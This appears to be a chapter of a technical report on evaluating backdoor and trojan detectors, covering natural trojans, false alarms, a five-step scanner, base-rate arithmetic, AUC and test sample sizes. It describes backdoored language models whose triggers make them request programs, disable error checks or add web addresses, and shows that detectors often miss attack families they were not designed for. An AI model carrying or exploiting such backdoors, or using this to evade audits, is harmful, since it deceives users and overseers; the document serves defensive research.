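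A change in training settings can cause false alarms. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed these false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in the test. Language models that audit weights can also mistake normal features for tampering. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), one such auditor attributed an attention sink to tampering, but many ordinary models have these sinks, which are word fragments that draw unusually high attention.

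### Natural trojans

Some alarms on clean models are harder to dismiss because the model has a weakness that an attacker could exploit. One such weakness is a natural trojan, a pattern that reliably makes a network misbehave even though nobody planted it.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet, mostly image classifiers, for weaknesses resembling 20 published backdoor attacks. They found 315 weaknesses, at least one in every model. In one classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to a single class. The planted backdoor they used for comparison had a patch covering 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could change the answer for 90% of test reviews.

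Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 weaknesses. A scanner that found them all would have flagged all 56 models, a false positive rate of 100% if only planted backdoors count as true positives. Tao and colleagues trace the weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data. They removed the weaknesses by retraining, which lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

For each of the first 12 rounds, the TrojAI test team instead took every research team's best detector and picked out the clean networks that at least half of these detectors got wrong. According to Reese and colleagues, these made up 1% to 14% of the clean networks in each round, and 126 of 1,730 (7%) overall. The largest group, 36 of 252, came from a round on text sentiment. Some of these may be coincidences. If four detectors each misjudged 10% of clean networks independently, at least two would be wrong about the same network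 roughly 5% of the time.

The test team compared the training records of the misjudged networks with those of 10,000 random groups of clean networks. In some rounds, the misjudged networks had received more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a network harder to fool. In the sentiment round, half of them had been trained on the same one of the 11 datasets, Amazon grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round. The team didn't establish that these networks had exploitable weaknesses, and the detectors might have done badly because a dataset was unfamiliar.

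In another TrojAI experiment, the team looked for natural weaknesses directly by designing patches to make each of round 11's traffic-sign classifiers misread signs. Large patches usually worked, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Patches covering 5% to 15% of a sign were a fairer comparison because they were about the size of the planted triggers. After the team excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of the small patches worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" and that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's scores.

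This conclusion may not hold for other models. Only one of the 108 clean networks in round 11 was misclassified by at least half of the detectors, the lowest share of any round. The test team had trained these networks to resist adversarial inputs. Tao and colleagues got their 93.8% result on an ordinary downloaded classifier, where the gap between natural and planted triggers may be much smaller.

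A natural trojan can also be an ordinary part of the scene. Reese and colleagues give the example of a satellite-image classifier that associates playing fields with schools. A military base could exploit this by building a football pitch. To look for such associations, the test team trained a classifier on satellite images of about 60 types of site and compared its error rates under different conditions. If the classifier gets m of n images wrong in one condition and m′ of n′ in another, the score is

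z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p = m/n, p′ = m′/n′ and p* is the error rate for both groups combined. For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rest by a score of 14.3. The team tried 288 time windows, so a score of about 3 could easily have arisen by chance, but not one of 14. A high score doesn't mean that the difference in error rates is large, however, because z also grows with the number of images. The team left for later work the question of whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

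There are no comparable figures for large language models. TrojAI's work on them measured attention in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models with planted backdoors. In Gemma 2, a trigger word drew more attention in the model poisoned with it than in a clean model or one poisoned with a different word. The test used five prompts for each trigger and did not estimate how common natural trojans are.

### When flagging a natural trojan is an error

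A natural trojan doesn't justify accusing a supplier of sabotage. But someone choosing a traffic-sign classifier for a car needs to know that a small patch can fool it, whether or not anyone planted the weakness. Tao and colleagues consider natural and planted backdoors equally dangerous because attackers can exploit both.

Testers should decide before the test whether they are looking for tampering or exploitable weaknesses, and should count natural trojans and true factual corrections separately from other false alarms.

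An examiner who recovers a trigger can try it on a second model trained independently on the same kind of data. If most natural trojans come from the data, the second model will often share them. The second model is unlikely to respond to a trigger that an attacker planted only in the first.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged model. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a tool that repairs the classifiers it flags. The tool wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean models, and repairing them lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Two other repair methods lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average, so an owner who used them automatically could seriously damage a clean model.

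### A scanner that could not clear any model

Tanveer's November 2026 scanner, which labelled every clean model it tested "suspicious", works in five steps:

1. Compare the weights with those of a trusted copy, if there is one.
2. Try rare and special word fragments as possible triggers.
3. Look for unusual activations.
4. Put the candidate triggers into chat-style prompts and search the replies for actions, such as starting a program or downloading a file, without carrying them out.
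5. Combine the evidence into a verdict.

The verdict is "backdoored" if the fourth step finds a dangerous action, "suspicious" if there is only weaker evidence, and "clean" if there is none. The table gives the results for 22 model files.

| Files | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The "backdoored" verdicts came with evidence an investigator could check. In an altered Phi-4-mini, a particular tag triggered a request to open Notepad. In an altered Llama 3.1, each of six fragments triggered a request to open the calculator.

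The "suspicious" verdicts were much less useful. Rare fragments can cause odd activations in healthy models, and every clean file had some anomaly. All of the clean files were judged "suspicious", but only one of the five backdoored files was, so in this collection the verdict was mild evidence that a file was clean.

The four correct detections are also weak evidence of how the scanner would perform elsewhere. Tanveer refined the verdict rule using these same files, after earlier versions raised false alarms, including one about a harmless tutorial on text encoding. Several of the backdoored files were variants of one Llama model. Even if all 22 files had been new and unrelated, detecting four of the five backdoored files would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 34%, at 95% confidence, and labelling none of the 17 clean files "backdoored" would be compatible with a false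 positive rate as high as 16%.

The scanner also covers less than its three labels suggest. It labelled a GPT-2 model with a backdoor planted by a fact-editing method only "suspicious", because the backdoor's output was not an action. A model with a false fact or no safety training would probably get the same label.

Such a tool is useful for deciding which models to investigate first. It took 7 to 146 seconds per file, and a recovered trigger gives the investigator something specific to test. Tanveer doesn't recommend using it to approve models.

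### What an alarm means when tampering is rare

When tampering is rare, even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 has been tampered with, and a detector flags 95% of tampered models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 95 of the 100 tampered models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct. If it flagged 0.1% of clean models instead, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and about 49% of its alarms would be correct.

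The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate (the share of models that contain tampering), t is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The table applies it to a detector that catches 95% of tampered models.

| Base rate | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
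| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% |

About half of TrojAI's networks had trojans, so its test sets resemble the top row. A row much further down probably fits the situation of a buyer who downloads popular models, though nobody knows the true base rate.

A pass can be informative even when an alarm is not. If one in 1,000 models is tampered with, the detector with 5% false positives passes five tampered models and 94,905 clean ones out of 100,000. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model has been tampered with from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000.

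A second detector can make alarms more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, about 27% of the models that both flag have been tampered with, up from 2% with one detector. But their mistakes may not be independent, because a natural trojan could set off both. The second alarm would then add little evidence.

### Why AUC hides the problem

The AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, but someone who screens thousands of models can use only the lowest rates. Suppose detector A scores 90% of tampered models above every clean one and scores the rest no differently from clean models. Its AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detector B also has an AUC of 0.95, but its scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for clean models and one for tampered ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 90% of tampered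 models and B catches 22%.

Tanveer's scanner is a more extreme case. Its verdicts have an AUC of 0.90 when ties count as half, but a buyer who accepted only files labelled "clean" would have rejected every file.

The AUC also doesn't measure whether the developer chose a good threshold. Bulut compared several ways of reading the same one-page summaries of weight changes, with thresholds fixed before the test. The table shows four of these methods.

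| Method | AUC | Backdoored models flagged, of 47 | Clean models flagged, of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra reads the page | 0.97 | 40 | 7 |
| Trained classifier ranks the rows | 0.95 | 15 | 0 |
| Fixed rule looks for new words in web addresses | 0.93 | 40 | 26 |
| Largest score on the page | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

The largest score has a respectable AUC but flagged nothing at its preset threshold. The trained classifier has a higher AUC than the fixed rule but caught fewer than half as many backdoors. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor of this kind, only about 4% of alarms would be correct even with the best method, GPT-6 Astra.

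Developers should report the detection rate and false positive rate at a fixed threshold, along with the share of alarms that would be correct at several plausible base rates. If a detector can abstain or answer "suspicious", they should count those cases separately, because leaving them out would make the detection and false positive rates look better.

### How many models to test

A detector that makes no mistakes in a small test may still have a high error rate. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

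p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The same formula works for false alarms.

| Tests without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a detector catches all 50 tampered models in a test, its miss rate could therefore still be as high as 5.8%. In the earlier example, about half the alarms were correct when the false positive rate was 0.1%. Showing that a detector's rate is that low requires testing it on 2,995 clean models without any false alarms. The largest clean test set in TrojAI's first 12 rounds had 252 networks, so even a test with no false alarms could only have shown that the rate was below about 1.2%.

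A test that allows no false alarms is risky because a good detector can fail it by chance. A detector that flags 2% of clean models has only a 30% chance of raising no alarms on 59 of them. Bulut used 320 clean models and decided in advance to allow up to nine alarms, which would still show a false positive rate below 5%. The same detector would pass that test about 90% of the time. Bulut's test produced seven alarms, which put the upper limit on the false positive rate at 4.1%.

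Setting the threshold also requires clean models, which must be separate from the ones in the test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* sets the threshold at the highest score among a group of clean models. If the group has n models, a similar new clean model has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold. The study used a single clean example to set the threshold for one of its language models, so the expected false positive rate was 50%. Reducing it to 1% would require 99 examples.

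These calculations assume independent models. Models that share a base model, dataset or training recipe tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the models come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of r, n models are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For 300 models in ten groups of 30, with a correlation of 0.2, this gives 44. A perfect result would then leave an error rate of up to about 6.6%, not 1%.

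Bulut's 47 backdoored models came from 16 random seeds, and models with the same seed shared trigger phrases and tasks. Bulut therefore resampled whole seeds instead of single models, and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 73% to 96% for the detection rate.

### The attack family as the unit of evidence

The number of models matters less when the claim is that a detector will catch unseen kinds of attack. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 299 models from each of seven held-out attack families and it catches every one. This is strong evidence about those seven families, but the sample size for predicting how it will do on an eighth is seven, not 2,093, because a detector often succeeds or fails on a whole family at once. Even a change of method within one family can make a detector fail completely, as when Bulut's detector missed every backdoor planted with an adapter.

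Testers first need to define failure, for example as catching fewer than 80% of an attack family's models at a false positive rate of 1%. If a detector has no failures in seven families, its failure rate on new families could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 10% would take 29 families without a failure, and lowering it to 5% would take 59. Researchers may not be able to find that many distinct families, so statistics alone are unlikely to show that a detector will catch the next new attack.

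The 35% figure is also too optimistic, because it is calculated as if the seven families were drawn at random from all the attacks a detector might face. Researchers usually test published attacks, and an informed attacker picks one that the detector misses.

Once a test has clearly shown whether a detector works on one family, adding another family is usually more useful than adding more models from the same one. Increasing the number of models in one family from 50 to 299 lowers the highest plausible miss rate from 5.8% to 1%. The 249 extra models could instead cover five other families, with about 50 models in each.

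Detectors can be much worse at catching attacks that their developer didn't choose. Bulut asked another language model, Gemini 4 Argon, to propose hidden changes without telling it how the detector worked. Two of the proposals that Bulut tested were harmful. One disabled an error check in the code the model wrote, and the other added an extra address to its web requests. GPT-6 Astra caught none of the eight models with the first change and two of the eight with the second. It caught 85% of models with the backdoor that Bulut had in mind when designing the method. Bulut considers this experiment too small for a conclusion, and it tested only two new kinds of backdoor, so its sample size for generalising to others is two.
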